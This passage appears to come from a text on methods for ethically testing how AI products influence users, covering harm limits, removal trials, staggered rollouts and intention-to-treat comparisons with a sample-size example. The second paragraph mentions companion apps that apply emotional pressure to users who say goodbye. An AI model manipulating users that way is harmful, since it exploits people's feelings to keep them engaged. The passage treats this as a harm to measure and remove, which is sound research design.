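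Debriefing can't undo a missed rent payment, so the study also needs limits on harm from the start. The researchers could cap the suggested figure, let people reverse any transfer, and stop the trial if overdrafts become more common in one group. They might exclude people in debt, but then the results would not apply to that group. The results would also hold only for volunteers. To partly check how much that matters, the researchers could randomly vary the payment for joining and see whether the effect changes as higher payments draw in more reluctant people.

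Researchers can study riskier kinds of influence by removing them from products that already use them. For example, some companion apps put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye. A company could randomly give half of its consenting users a neutral farewell instead, then compare how long the two groups stay and how they feel a week later. The difference would measure the effect of the existing pressure on real users, and nobody would receive more of it than before. This is the easiest kind of trial to justify for vulnerable people, though it requires a company willing to find out whether its product does harm.

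A staggered release suits a change that a company plans to make anyway. Suppose the company adds a warning to its assistant and releases it to another randomly chosen quarter of consenting users each week. For the first three weeks, researchers can compare users who have the warning with those who don't yet have it. In the fourth week everyone has it and no comparison group remains, so the trial can't measure an effect that takes months to build up.

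If a protective setting should remain optional, the company can randomly offer it to half of those users and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. Comparing those who accept with those who refuse would bring back self-selection. Suppose 40 per cent accept, and the setting changes their savings by 2 points. The average difference between the two halves is 0.8 points, and detecting it takes about 9,800 people in each half, compared with 1,570 if everyone accepted.
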